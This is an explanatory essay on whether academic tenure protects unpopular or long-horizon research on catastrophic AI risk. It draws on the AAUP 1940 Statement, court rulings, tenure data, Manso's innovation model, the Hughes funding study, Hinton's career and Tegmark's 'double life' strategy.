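# Tenure as protection for unpopular and long-horizon research on AI risk

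## What tenure guarantees and how long it takes to earn

Tenure is an academic appointment without an end date. A university can dismiss a tenured professor only for serious cause, such as research fraud, or in exceptional circumstances, such as a financial emergency. In the United States, an academic normally earns tenure through a probationary period of five to seven years, called the "tenure track". The university then either makes the appointment permanent or lets the person go. Defenders of tenure argue that scholars who cannot easily lose their jobs can pursue questions that annoy people or take a long time to answer, and that society gains from the results.

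Research on catastrophic AI risk tests that argument. Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction. Some of this research is unpopular. A colleague who regards the danger as science fiction may think it a waste of a position, and a professor who calls for limits on AI development may antagonise companies that fund the department and hire its students. Some of it is long-horizon, meaning that results, or any use for them, may take many years to appear, because the work concerns systems more capable than today's and nobody can yet check whether a proposed safeguard would hold. Often the work has only one of these properties. An open letter demanding a halt to AI training takes an afternoon to write but can make enemies, so its writer needs a rule that stops the university from punishing opinions. A mathematical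 theory of how learning systems acquire goals might take a decade and offend nobody, so the theorist needs a salary that does not depend on this year's results. Researchers whose slow projects involve experiments also need equipment and assistants.

### The 1940 Statement

The reference text for American tenure is the *1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure*. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) negotiated it with the Association of American Colleges, which represented college administrators. The Statement binds universities that have written it into their contracts or faculty handbooks, but it is not a law. Tufts University in Massachusetts, for instance, copied the central passage word for word into its tenure policy. When tenured professors there sued, the state's highest court treated "academic freedom" and "economic security" as substantive terms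 of the contract (Justice Kafker, *Henry H. Wortis & others vs. Trustees of Tufts College*, 2024).

Those two phrases correspond to the drafters' two purposes for tenure: freedom, and enough economic security to attract able people to the profession. The freedom has three parts.

- **Research.** Professors may investigate what they choose and publish the results, provided they perform their other duties adequately. For research done for money they need an understanding with the university.
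- **Teaching.** They may discuss their subject freely in class, but should not bring in controversial material that has no relation to it.
- **Public speech.** They may speak and write as citizens without censorship or discipline by the institution. In return they should be accurate, show restraint, respect other people's opinions and make clear that they are not speaking for the university.

A computer scientist who tells a newspaper that AI could kill everyone relies mainly on the freedom of public speech, which carries the most conditions. A hostile administration could argue that such a forecast lacks "appropriate restraint". The drafters allowed charges when public remarks raise grave doubts about a professor's fitness for the post. In 1964 an AAUP committee narrowed this provision, saying that an opinion voiced as a citizen is grounds for dismissal only if it clearly demonstrates unfitness,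 and that the university should weigh the person's whole record as a teacher and scholar. Professors still face some risk when they speak about their own field, since a badly argued forecast about AI reflects more on an AI researcher's competence than on a chemist's.

After probation, the Statement allows a university to end the appointment only for "adequate cause", demonstrable financial exigency, or retirement for age (federal law has since barred American universities from setting a retirement age for professors). Tufts also allows termination when a programme closes. The Statement does not define adequate cause, so much of the protection comes from procedure. Where the facts are in dispute, the professor must receive written charges and a hearing before every body that will judge the case, may bring an adviser, and has access to a full record. If the charge is incompetence, other scholars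 must testify. A professor dismissed for reasons other than "moral turpitude" keeps their salary for at least a year. An administrator who thinks AI risk is a foolish subject would therefore have to make that case in front of other academics.

Dismissals of this kind do happen. Harvard removed the business professor Francesca Gino in 2025 after an internal investigation found falsified data in Gino's research (Carapezza, 2025, *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties*). Gino denies the allegations. In November 2026 a federal judge upheld the university's power to act under its rule on "grave misconduct or neglect of duty" (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*). The procedure can also reverse a dismissal. In November 2025 San José State University fired the tenured professor Sang Hea Kil over pro-Palestinian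 protests, and an arbitrator ordered Kil's reinstatement the following June, after Kil had spent nearly seven months out of the job (Reichman, 2026, *A Big Win for Academic Freedom*).

### What tenure leaves out

Tenure secures a post, but the 1940 Statement does not guarantee grants, laboratory space, computing power, students or the respect of colleagues. A researcher can keep the title while losing most of what the research requires.

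The Tufts dispute was about whether tenure guarantees pay and laboratory space. Under policies that the medical school issued between 2016 and 2019, tenured scientists had to cover half of their salaries with outside research funding. When eight of them fell short, the school cut their pay, reduced their full-time status, in some cases to part-time, and shrank or closed their laboratories, though they could still use other space. Kafker and the other justices found nothing in the tenure documents that guaranteed the laboratories. They did not settle the question of pay, because they held that "economic security" was ambiguous and that a trial would have to establish what professors at such a school could reasonably expect. The professors eventually won (TaxProf Blog, *This round to the profs, BUT*, May 2026; Manganis, *Attys For Tufts Profs Didn't Blink In A Tenure Standoff*, May 2026), more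 than six years after filing suit.

Medical schools are unusual in that the great majority tie scientists' pay at least partly to measures such as grant income, but researchers well beyond medicine also depend on grants. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a study of more than 12,000 American academics, describes laboratory fields as reliant on grants and on teams of doctoral students and postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after the PhD). Grants have also become less dependable. *Faculty Pay After the Pandemic* (2026), a salary report from the National Education Association, a teachers' union, links recent disruption of federal research funding to uncertainty over the grants from which some faculty draw salaries or summer pay.

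Experimental work on AI requires computing power, and a tenured professor who wants to train or test large models still has to persuade a funder, a company or the university to pay for it. Students are free to choose another supervisor, and may well do so if they fear that the topic will hurt them on the job market. Tenure also does not guarantee grant money, prizes or the respect of peers, which Tripodi and colleagues list among the things that may keep professors working hard after they earn it.

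Tenure therefore protects some kinds of slow research better than others. A philosopher or mathematician who needs little beyond a salary and a library can spend ten years on one problem, but an experimenter has to satisfy a grant committee every few years, and the committee may not be willing to wait that long for results.

### From the start of a PhD to tenure

In the United States, the path to tenure begins with a doctorate. People who completed one in computing in 2024 had taken a median of 5.7 years from the start of the doctoral programme, and their median age was 30.8, according to *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*, a table from NCSES, the federal statistics office for science and engineering. Some then move straight into an assistant professorship, while others first spend several years as postdocs or in industry. Among new computing doctorates with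 a definite job or position, the share going into postdocs rose by 6 to 8 percentage points from 2023 to 2024, according to NCSES's *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities*.

Under the AAUP rules, probation on the tenure track should last no more than seven years, and the university must give at least a year's notice to anyone it does not intend to keep, so in practice it decides by the sixth year. Academics call this "up or out" because a candidate who is denied tenure cannot stay on as an assistant professor and must leave after one final year.

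| Stage | Usual length | Years since starting the PhD, at the end of the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in computing | About 6 years | About 6 |
| Postdoc or other work before the tenure track | None to about 8 years | 6 to 14 |
| Tenure track, up to the decision | About 6 years | 12 to 20 |

The range in the last row is based on Tripodi and colleagues, who compared people who received tenure 6 to 14 years after the PhD. Their sample spans 15 disciplines, so it is only a rough guide to computing. A student who started a doctorate in autumn 2026 and never lost a year would come up for tenure in about 2038, at about 37. A new assistant professor hired at the same time would come up by 2032. Inside Higher Ed reported that virtually all doctoral universities let people stop the tenure clock, so parental leave or illness can push the date back further.

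The criteria for tenure matter as much as the date of the decision. In one of the letters granting tenure to the scientists who later sued it, Tufts praised the professor's ability to publish innovative studies and win research funding in a competitive area, along with invitations to speak at selective meetings. It cited a consistent record of federal grants in another letter and a national and international reputation in a third. All of these depend on opinions that other people in the field form within a few years. A candidate with an unpopular topic has to win over sceptical reviewers, and a candidate with a long-horizon project may have nothing finished to show them.

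On paper, the 1940 Statement gives teachers on probation the same academic freedom as the rest of the faculty. But a university must bring charges and prove them to remove a tenured professor, while it can let an assistant professor go by giving timely notice that it won't renew the appointment. If a committee found a candidate's work on AI risk embarrassing, the candidate might never learn that this had affected the decision. The AAUP recognised the problem in 1970 and recommended a complaints procedure for probationary teachers who believe the university has violated their academic freedom, but the teachers have to bring the complaint themselves.

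### Who has tenure, and where

Most American academics do not have tenure. In autumn 2023 about 23 percent of faculty held full-time tenured posts and another 9 percent were on the tenure track, according to Colby's *Data Snapshot*, which uses federal data that exclude medical schools. The remaining 68 percent held contingent posts, which cannot lead to tenure. In 1987 the tenured share was about 39 percent. Between 2002 and 2023 the number of full-time tenured posts grew by about 6 percent while full-time contingent posts grew by about 65 percent, so the tenured share did not fall mainly because universities abolished tenured jobs.

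Tenured and tenure-track positions are more common at the most research-intensive universities, where most research happens and about half of faculty held one. Excluding part-timers, who make up roughly half of the workforce, also raises the share considerably. NEA found that 41 percent of full-time faculty were neither tenured nor on the tenure track in 2024–25, so about 59 percent were one or the other.

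Britain ended tenure in the American sense for new appointments. The *Education Reform Act 1988* set up commissioners with the power to rewrite university statutes so that universities could make academics redundant. The change applied to anyone appointed or promoted on or after 20 November 1987. A university may make academics redundant when it stops an activity or needs fewer people for a particular kind of work. The Act also required the commissioners to have regard to academics' freedom to voice "controversial or unpopular opinions" without risking their jobs. The law therefore gives some protection to an academic who publishes an unpopular paper, but a university may still close the whole line of research if it has a sufficient reason and allows an appeal. Closure is the more serious threat to someone ten years into a long-horizon project.

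Canada has kept tenure, usually under terms set by collective agreements between a university and its faculty union. A professor who loses a post can generally take the case to an arbitrator, much as Kil did in California.

Most established British academics still have open-ended contracts despite the loss of tenure. In 2024–25, these contracts covered 94 percent of staff who both teach and do research, and 96 percent of professors, according to Sahin (2026), in *UK academia risks becoming a two-tier workforce*. Staff with research-only jobs, the usual position of a postdoc, are far less secure. About 64 percent of them were on fixed-term contracts, which Sahin attributes to time-limited outside funding and the cycle of project grants. A university does not need to dismiss a researcher on such a contract, whatever they study, because it can wait for the funding to run out.

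## The case that job security makes unpopular research possible

Defenders of tenure think that the fear of losing a job makes researchers timid. Miron, an economist who finds the argument unpersuasive, summarizes it in an Econlib column as the claim that, without tenure, faculty feel too much pressure to avoid risky or controversial topics.

Employers have trouble telling failure on a hard problem from idleness. A dean who dismisses everyone with nothing to show for five years' work will remove some of the boldest researchers along with some idlers, and the remaining faculty will learn that hard problems are risky to work on. Economists have modeled this problem. They have also found a reason for tenure that concerns hiring and has little to do with bold research.

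### Hiring people better than oneself

University administrators usually can't judge whether a young logician or microbiologist is any good, so they rely on the professors already in the department. Carmichael (1988), in *Incentives in Academics*, saw the administration's main problem as making sure those professors are willing to hire the best candidates.

Suppose that a department of ten has to dismiss its weakest member every five years. A middling professor who helps hire a brilliant candidate drops a place in the ranking, while one who helps hire a dull candidate gains some protection. If enough professors vote this way, each round of hiring makes the department worse. *Tenure and Faculty Self-Selection* (2010), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, says that professors who expected to lose their jobs by hiring someone better would hire only incompetents. Tenure removes that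 motive. Carmichael's model also fits the way universities sometimes close a whole department in a budget crisis, since dismissing only the weakest members would bring back the fear of strong colleagues.

The argument applies only partly to research on AI risk. Tenured professors of machine learning have less reason to keep out a newcomer whose work might make theirs look dated, but they may still worry about their grants, students and standing, which tenure doesn't protect. And if they sincerely believe that catastrophic AI risk is a silly subject, they won't regard a candidate who studies it as better than themselves, and tenure lets them keep voting against such candidates for thirty years.

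If tenure is so useful to universities, it is also puzzling that they use it less and less. Cater, Lew and Pivato (2017), in *The Efficiency of Tenure Contracts in Academic Employment*, raise this objection to efficiency explanations in general. A follower of Carmichael could reply that universities hire most contingent staff to teach, and seldom ask them to choose colleagues. Cater, Lew and Pivato are also unconvinced by Freeman's 1977 theory that tenure compensates cautious people for the riskiness of research, because other employers also have cautious staff with uncertain output and pay them without having to forgive very poor performance.

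### Why the threat of dismissal favours safe work

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) makes the economic argument that bears most directly on unpopular research. It concerns the choice between sticking with a proven method, which economists call exploitation, and trying a new one to find out whether it is better, which they call exploration.

Suppose a researcher has two periods to work in. The old method succeeds half the time. The new method either always works or never works, and one attempt would show which. The researcher thinks there is a 35 percent chance that it works.

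With a secure job, a researcher who tries the new method first can expect 0.35 successes in the first period. In the second period, there is a 35 percent chance of having a method that always works, which adds 0.35, and a 65 percent chance of going back to the old method, which works half the time and so adds 0.325. The total is 1.025, slightly more than the 1.0 expected from using the old method twice. If the university dismisses anyone who fails in the first period, the researcher can't go back, and starting with the old method gives more expected successes.

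| | Old method first | New method first |
|---|---|---|
| Secure job | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.35 + 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.5 = 1.025 |
| Dismissal after a first failure | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.70 |

The dismissal rule harms the university before anyone is dismissed, because a researcher who knows the rule never tries the new method. Dismissing a researcher need not harm the university, since it can hire a replacement who uses the old method in the second period.

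Manso shows that exploring a new method is worthwhile when *q*, the initial estimate of its success rate, is at least *p* − *p*(*r* − *p*) / (1 + *r* − *p*), where *p* is the old method's success rate and *r* is the estimate for the new method after one success. Here *p* is 0.5 and *r* is 1, so the threshold is 33.3 percent. Under the dismissal rule it rises to 37.5 percent. In this small example, job security changes the decision only for ideas with a chance of success between those two figures, because a researcher would try a more promising idea anyway and a less promising one isn't worth trying.

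Longer careers make exploration more attractive because researchers have more time to use what they find. Over ten periods, a secure researcher should try any such method that has more than a one-in-eleven chance of working. Other people can use the discovery too. Manso points out that a team should accept bigger early losses so that one member can look for something better, and in science the team includes everyone who reads the paper. Still, some new ideas are not worth trying. In Manso's illustrative example, the new method starts with a 30 percent chance of success, which rises only to 70 percent after a success, so exploring yields 0.86 expected successes, compared with 1.0 from the established method. Manso uses the example to show what it would take to get someone to explore, whether or not exploring is a good idea.

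So far the researcher has cared only about successes. Manso's full model adds an employer who can't see what the researcher is doing, and a researcher who may prefer to do nothing. The threat of dismissal then discourages both idleness and exploration, because idlers and explorers both tend to fail. If the new method takes much more effort than the old one, the main danger is that the researcher will return to conventional work. The employer then does best by promising to keep people whom it would later prefer to dismiss. If the new work is easy or enjoyable, idleness is the bigger worry, and the employer should be quicker to dismiss than it would otherwise be.

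It seems fair to count ridicule from colleagues among the drawbacks of a new method. If so, the model supports job security most strongly for work that other people dislike. The support is weaker for a researcher who would rather study AI risk than anything else, because that person is hardly tempted by conventional work.

A series of short contracts is worse than one long contract at encouraging researchers to try new methods. Paying for early success pushes the researcher towards the old method, which succeeds more often at first, while paying for early failure attracts people who won't work. To encourage the new method, the employer has to promise from the start to reward later success. Manso proves that when the new method is costly enough, no series of short contracts will get anyone to try it. A postdoc whose funding ends in two years is in much the same position.

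Manso names tenure as an example of the necessary commitment, but tenure provides only part of the ideal contract, which also rewards long-term success. *Incentives for Innovation* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2008) describes a laboratory experiment in which participants ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods and could either fine-tune the previous manager's choices or try a new strategy, such as changing location. Ederer and Manso report in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* that participants innovated more and performed better when their pay tolerated early failure and rewarded later success than when they were paid by results throughout or received a fixed wage. A tenured salary on its own is close to a fixed wage. Prizes, promotion and reputation normally provide the reward for long-term success, but researchers receive few of these for working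 on a subject their field dislikes.

The model also depends on feedback. In the example, the researcher learns after one period whether the new method works and drops it if it doesn't. Without that information, the only choices are to use the new method twice, for an expected 0.70 successes, or the old one twice, for 1.0, and a permanent job doesn't change either number. Much long-horizon research on AI risk at least partly lacks this feedback. Tenure would let a theorist continue such work for decades but would not help the theorist judge when to stop.

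### Patient funding for biologists

In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a scientist at the University of Utah, applied to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, for a grant covering three projects. The reviewers liked two of them. They thought the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, was almost certain to fail and strongly recommended dropping it. Capecchi put nearly all the laboratory's effort into it anyway. He later called this "a big gamble", because his funding would have ended abruptly if he hadn't produced good data in time. Four years later the method had worked, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for it.

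In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) examined whether more scientists would take risks if failure had milder consequences. They compared biologists on ordinary NIH grants with biologists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private non-profit. A typical NIH grant lasted three to five years, paid for a specified project, and was hard to renew if the project failed. Hughes usually appointed people for five years and let them change direction whenever they liked. It gave them detailed advice from eminent scientists, and if it ended their appointment, it kept funding them for two more years.

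Hughes reviewed its investigators leniently at first and more strictly later. Around 15 percent lost their appointments at the first review, and 28 percent of the remainder did at the second. How much they had published made no detectable difference to the first decision but a clear difference to the second. No investigator was appointed for life, so the arrangement was closer to a long, forgiving probation than to tenure.

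Hughes chose people who were already outstanding, so a comparison with average biologists would have been useless. Azoulay and colleagues instead compared 73 investigators whom Hughes appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious prizes for young biologists. These prizes were small, one-off grants, so the winners still needed NIH money. The researchers asked Hughes administrators what the selection committees looked for, and used the answers to estimate each scientist's chance of selection from factors such as influential papers published as head of a laboratory, federal funding, gender and type of laboratory. They gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled Hughes appointees. They dropped four Hughes scientists whose records were too strong to match and 45 prize winners whom Hughes would have been very unlikely to pick, which left 417 people. Their preferred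 estimates compare how much each group's output changed after the appointments, so fixed differences in talent or personality cancel out.

Hughes scientists published 39 percent more papers than expected from the comparison group. They published 55 percent more papers in the top 5 percent by citations for their year, and 97 percent more in the top 1 percent. They also published about 35 percent more papers that were cited less than their own least cited paper from before the appointment. Their subjects shifted further from their earlier work, and papers in a wider range of journals cited their work.

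The Hughes scientists' failures are the best evidence that the funding changed what people attempted. If Hughes had merely picked rising stars, we would expect more successes but not more failures. The timing also fits, because the two groups published at much the same rate for about three years after the appointments, and the Hughes scientists pulled ahead only after four or five. NIH reviewers scored the Hughes scientists' grant proposals worse than those of the prize winners. Azoulay and colleagues suspect that the reviewers were too cautious, though they acknowledge that people with Hughes money may have put less work into their applications.

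Hughes did not choose its investigators at random, however, and an expert committee may be good at spotting scientists who are about to branch out. Hughes also gave its investigators generous budgets, and per dollar they published no more papers than NIH grantees. Azoulay and colleagues think the incentives mattered most, but they could not fully separate their effects from those of the money. They also doubt that the results would carry over to less exceptional scientists or to a much larger programme, since good feedback takes eminent people's time. Citations are also an awkward measure here, because they show what other researchers found useful, and a correct but unwelcome paper might receive very few.

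Hughes considered only people who already had tenure or were on the tenure track, and the typical appointee was close to a tenure decision. Because the prize winners had similar careers, the study compares long-term funding that tolerates failure with shorter, less tolerant funding among people with similar jobs. It supports Manso's claim that tolerance of failure encourages exploration. It also suggests that a laboratory scientist with tenure can remain cautious if the grants are short.

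### How neural networks survived

Neural networks are programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of many simple connections, loosely as a brain does. They are the basis of modern AI, but for long periods most researchers expected little of them. Funding dried up more than once, in periods known as "AI winters". The University of Toronto, citing the academy that awards the Nobel Prize in Physics, credits Geoffrey Hinton with persisting in the 1990s after the scientific community had lost interest. Hinton shared the 2024 prize. Since 2023, he and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the technology, have warned publicly about its dangers.

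Hinton began this work without a permanent job. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) lists research and visiting posts in Sussex, San Diego and Cambridge, followed by an assistant professorship at Carnegie Mellon University in 1982. Two of the founding papers date from his five years there. One, from 1985, introduced a learning procedure for networks called Boltzmann machines. The other, from 1986, popularised back-propagation, which works out how much each connection contributed to an error so that training can correct it. Tenure at Toronto therefore can't explain how the research started, but it may help explain why it continued.

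In 1987 Hinton moved to the University of Toronto as a full professor, a rank that normally carries tenure. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), funded by governments, foundations and private donors, played a large part in the move. Toronto Life reports that Hinton disliked American policy in Latin America and the military's dominance of AI funding, and that CIFAR offered academic freedom, a decent salary and a related position at the university. Hinton told CIFAR that its fellowship was part of the reason for coming. Because the secure job and the outside funding began together, their effects can't be separated for the first eleven years.

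Hinton's later career offers a little evidence about how much his research depended on CIFAR. He held its fellowship from 1987 to 1998 and again from 2004 to 2014. Between fellowships, he spent three years directing a new research unit at University College London, then returned to his Toronto professorship in 2001. The *Curriculum Vitae* lists journal papers for every year of the gap, including a 2002 paper on a faster way to train certain networks. Hinton could evidently continue his research without CIFAR, given a senior post and some research money. In the University of Toronto's *In his words*, he gives much of the credit for progress on neural networks to basic, curiosity-driven research, and praises the Canadian government's research council for funding it.

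The CIFAR fellowship also gave Hinton time to pursue research alongside teaching. In 2004 Hinton, Bengio and others persuaded CIFAR to start a programme on neural computation, which Hinton led for ten years. *Turing Award honours CIFAR’s ‘pioneers of AI’* (Farrow, 2019) dates the collaboration of Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun from that programme. The following year the programme held its first summer school, for 28 students (Sandusky, 2024, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*). By 2006 Hinton and colleagues had published influential methods for training networks with many layers. Farrow and Sandusky were writing for CIFAR, which has an interest in taking credit, but their general account is plausible. A professor with tenure can work alone on an unfashionable idea, but needs students and colleagues to turn it into a field.

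LeCun's career also complicates the case for tenure, because he spent the 1990s at AT&T's industrial laboratories, where nobody had academic tenure, and developed networks there that could read handwriting. A company can support work on an unfashionable idea as long as managers see some use for it, but it can also control what its researchers say in public.

Neural network research was also less marginal than is often claimed. Hinton published papers on it in *Nature* in 1992 and in *Science* in 1995, when the field was supposedly being shunned. A sceptical editor could check whether a network recognised more digits than a rival program. A researcher who argues that future systems may escape human control has no equally simple demonstration to offer, and may need protection for longer before colleagues are persuaded.

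People tell the story of neural networks because the research eventually succeeded. Tenured professors have presumably also spent whole careers on bad ideas, but few people write about those. The neural-network case shows that patient support can sustain a good idea until it succeeds, but not how many bad ideas universities had to support along the way or whether doing so was worthwhile.

### The years before tenure

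Academics get this protection only after a probation that seems to discourage exploration. Tripodi and colleagues found that publication rates climb steeply on the tenure track and typically peak in the year before tenure. Differences in output between colleagues also shrink as the decision approaches and widen again afterwards, as one would expect if everyone were working to the same standard. They suggest that the deadline may push people towards achievable projects, and they found more novel work after tenure, although its impact was lower. Brogaard, Engelberg and Van Wesep (2018) report in *Do Economists Swing for the Fences after Tenure?* that economists' most cited work also peaks around tenure.

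A longer version of the earlier example shows how strong the pressure can be. The researcher now has ten periods, an old method that works half of the time, and a new idea with a 20 percent chance of always working. A researcher whose job is secure from the start should try the idea at once, because doing so gives 5.6 expected successes, compared with 5.0 from the old method alone. Suppose instead that the university reviews the researcher after the first period, dismisses anyone who has failed, and gives everyone else a job for life. Trying the idea at once then gives only 2.0 expected successes, while using the old method first and trying the idea after the review gives 3.0. A sensible researcher therefore waits, although half of those who wait still lose their jobs because the old method fails in the first period.

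Defenders of tenure reply that probation itself offers some shelter. Manso observes that universities usually guarantee untenured researchers a period in which they can't be dismissed, and a six-year probation lasts longer than most grants. Defenders also argue that universities need some way to find out whom to protect. If universities gave out permanent jobs straight after the doctorate, they would attract people who wanted a quiet life along with people who wanted to take risks. Manso's model doesn't solve that problem, because it treats all workers as the same type. Manso leaves to later research the design of contracts that attract creative people and deter idlers.

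The reply about shelter works for projects that pay off within a few years, but less well for slower ones. In the Hughes study, established scientists with generous funding took four or five years to pull ahead of their peers. A new assistant professor has to set up a laboratory and recruit students first, and the university decides on tenure by the sixth year. Even if a risky project succeeded on the Hughes timetable, its results would appear just as the committee began asking others in the field to assess the candidate.

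## The case for waiting until after tenure

A junior academic who believes that probation rewards quick, conventional results can produce those first and save the unpopular subject for after tenure. Senior academics recommend this, though mostly for subjects other than AI.

### Who gives the advice

The clearest statements concern popular writing. For *Scientists Should Speak Out More*, published in Scientific American in October 2016, two neuroscientists and a journalist asked prominent science communicators how fame had affected their careers. Some advised junior scientists to wait, though the interviewers had expected them to encourage public writing. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist and 2002 Nobel laureate in economics, said that an assistant professor who writes books for the general public probably won't get tenure "because you're not serious". At research universities, he said, people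 should stick to research "until you get tenure and quite a bit later". Daniel Gilbert, a Harvard psychologist who started writing for the public in 2000 as a tenured full professor, said, "I wouldn't advise young, untenured professors to do this."

Others give the same advice about controversial subjects. In *Silence in the Classroom*, a report on a survey of 6,269 American faculty by the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), which campaigns for free speech, Honeycutt (2024) writes that faculty without tenure "are encouraged to wait till they have tenure to explore certain topics". This is Honeycutt's own summary. The survey did not measure how many people had received such advice, although untenured respondents were more likely to expect to censor themselves. Two anecdotes describe similar warnings. After a Cornell professor spoke up in a faculty meeting, a senior colleague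 told the professor to shut up for the sake of the tenure vote. Someone warned a University of Nebraska professor that being outspoken could put future employment at risk. Neither anecdote mentions AI, and when FIRE asked people about times they had felt unable to speak, they most often described disputes over diversity policy.

Some of the advice has nothing to do with controversy. In *Two regrettable rules for junior scholars*, Fletcher tells new faculty to settle for solid teaching, be wary of projects with students and protect their research days: "Survive the gate first. Build the ideal academic life after." A mentor who thinks better teaching can wait would presumably think the same of a speculative side project.

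There are very few documented cases of anyone telling a junior academic to leave AI risk alone until tenure. If people give such advice, they probably do so in private. The closest published version is *Academic research*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, which advises people who want to do as much good as possible. It draws on interviews with ten successful academics, most of whom recommended first building expertise and a strong publication record, because the record brings the jobs and funding that later let researchers choose their own questions. The guide applies this to advocacy too, and names extinction risks as a subject on which the public needs credible experts. But it also recommends spending some time early on projects that researchers consider extremely valuable, and it treats a seven-year delay to urgent work as a real drawback. *The career and the community* (2019) isn't about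 tenure, but it similarly recommends spending the first few years building "career capital", meaning skills and other assets that help later. It was written for members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence to do the most good.

Some people have earned tenure without following the advice to wait. In *A Promise with Community and Ancestors*, written on accepting tenure at Cornell, Matias (2026) welcomes the financial stability but adds, "I didn't wait for tenure to act on principle".

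### Why waiting might do more good

The best argument for waiting is that a candidate who fails to get tenure loses the job, and with it the title, the students and the laboratory. Getting back in is hard. 80,000 Hours cites a finding that in 2010 fewer than 15 percent of new American PhDs in science, engineering and health had found a tenure-track post within three years, and reports that almost everyone in academia warns against taking a break after the doctorate. On this view, six years of caution are worth it for the thirty years of freedom that follow. Failure isn't always final. After Harvard refused tenure to the astronomer Carl Sagan in the 1960s, he moved to Cornell and became the best-known astronomer in the world, but most people who are denied tenure can't count on a recovery like that.

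The second step concerns credibility. If a professor with a strong record in ordinary machine learning warns that AI could kill everyone, colleagues can't easily attribute the warning to ignorance or a lack of other work. There is a little evidence that established researchers have more freedom to do unusual things. Azagra-Caro and Pavone surveyed 2,500 Spanish "artistic researchers" for *The effect of scientific impact on science communication through art* and found that greater scientific impact went with less public communication through art up to a threshold, and with more beyond it. Communicating through art is very different from forecasting catastrophe, though. The record also has to be in a relevant field. 80,000 Hours warns that people who publish in areas unrelated to their long-term plans may get pigeonholed there and fail to learn what they need. The papers that most impress a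 machine learning committee may also be the ones that make AI more capable, which is a more awkward problem for someone worried about AI.

A tenured convert can also protect students. A computing doctorate lasts about as long as the tenure track, so a student who joins an assistant professor in the third year of probation will be halfway through when the university decides whether the supervisor stays. A tenured supervisor can promise to stay until the student finishes, vote on hiring, and write influential references. As an example of what a senior sponsor can do, 80,000 Hours cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and recruited people who would have struggled to do the same work elsewhere. But the institute closed in 2024, and a sponsor can't offer more protection than the university is willing to support. A supervisor's tenure also helps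 little once the student applies for jobs in other departments.

Finally, waiting keeps the choice open. A professor known for conventional work can take up AI risk at any time after tenure, while someone who has lost an academic post over AI risk can't easily return and try the conventional route. Sam Bowman, who studies language models, announced getting tenure at New York University and then announced a new AI safety research group there. This shows that such a switch is possible, although Bowman doesn't describe having put off the subject until tenure. Switching is easier in some fields than others. A mathematician needs little more than time to move to a new problem, whereas a biologist may have spent years on techniques that suit only one area.

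The case for waiting depends on how much it raises the chance of tenure. Suppose a new assistant professor has six years before the tenure decision and thirty after it, a year of work on AI risk is worth the same whenever it happens, and people who fail to get tenure do no more of it. Starting at once then gains six years of work, while waiting gains thirty years multiplied by the increase in the chance of tenure. Waiting therefore yields more work only if it raises that chance by more than 20 percentage points. Other assumptions would change this threshold considerably.

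| Assumption | Increase in the chance of tenure that waiting must bring |
|---|---|
| All years count equally, and people who fail to get tenure stop | 6 ÷ 30 = 20 points |
| A year with tenure is worth twice as much, thanks to students and credibility | 6 ÷ 60 = 10 points |
| All years count equally, but people who fail to get tenure carry on elsewhere at half the value | 6 ÷ 15 = 40 points |

The people who recommend waiting don't say how large they think the penalty is. Kahneman's "likely" suggests a large penalty for popular books, but that was only his impression. The calculation also assumes that the professor will still want to do the work after six years and that there will still be time for it to matter. If either assumption is doubtful, waiting has to bring a larger increase to be worthwhile.

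### Max Tegmark's double life

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, received a similar warning and responded differently. In *Everything in the Universe Is Made of Math*, a book extract, he describes finding an email from a senior professor one Friday morning in Princeton. Its subject line was "Not an easy e-mail to write", and it began, "Your crackpot papers are not helping you."

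The professor, who edited a leading journal, thought it was bad luck for Tegmark that good journals had accepted such papers, because publication took away their "funny" side. The professor's own journal would never have accepted the latest one. In the email, the professor wrote that colleagues saw this side of Tegmark as a bad omen for his development, and warned that his future might be in jeopardy unless he separated it completely from his serious research, or perhaps gave it up and kept it for the pub. Tegmark forwarded the email to his father, who replied with a line from Dante about following your own path and letting people talk.

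The offending paper argued that the physical world is a mathematical object, whereas most physicists would say only that mathematics describes it. The paper had nothing to do with AI, and Tegmark turned to AI risk later. Discover's *Is the Universe Actually Made of Math?* reports that he needed four attempts to get an early version of the paper published. *Our Mathematical Universe*, a post about Tegmark's book of the same name, includes a review that dates the email to 1998 and describes it as a warning against research on multiple universes, a slightly different subject from the one Tegmark gives.

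Tegmark had gone into physics for the biggest questions, but expected that working only on those would land him a job at McDonald's. So he adopted what he calls a "Dr. Jekyll/Mr. Hyde Strategy". He believed academics don't hold a colleague's spare-time interests against them as long as those interests don't distract from the day job. When anyone in authority asked what he worked on, and in his job applications, he described his mainstream work in cosmology, while he pursued the speculative questions in private.

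Tegmark says this strategy succeeded beyond his wildest expectations. He became an assistant professor at the University of Pennsylvania, received tenure there in 2003, and moved to MIT the following year, according to Big Think's *Max Tegmark*. Once established at MIT, he felt he owed the scientific community a debt, and he describes a "moral obligation to more junior scientists" to bring Mr. Hyde out of the closet and push the boundary a little. This somewhat supports the idea that tenured converts will try to help the next generation, though he doesn't say which junior scientists it helped.

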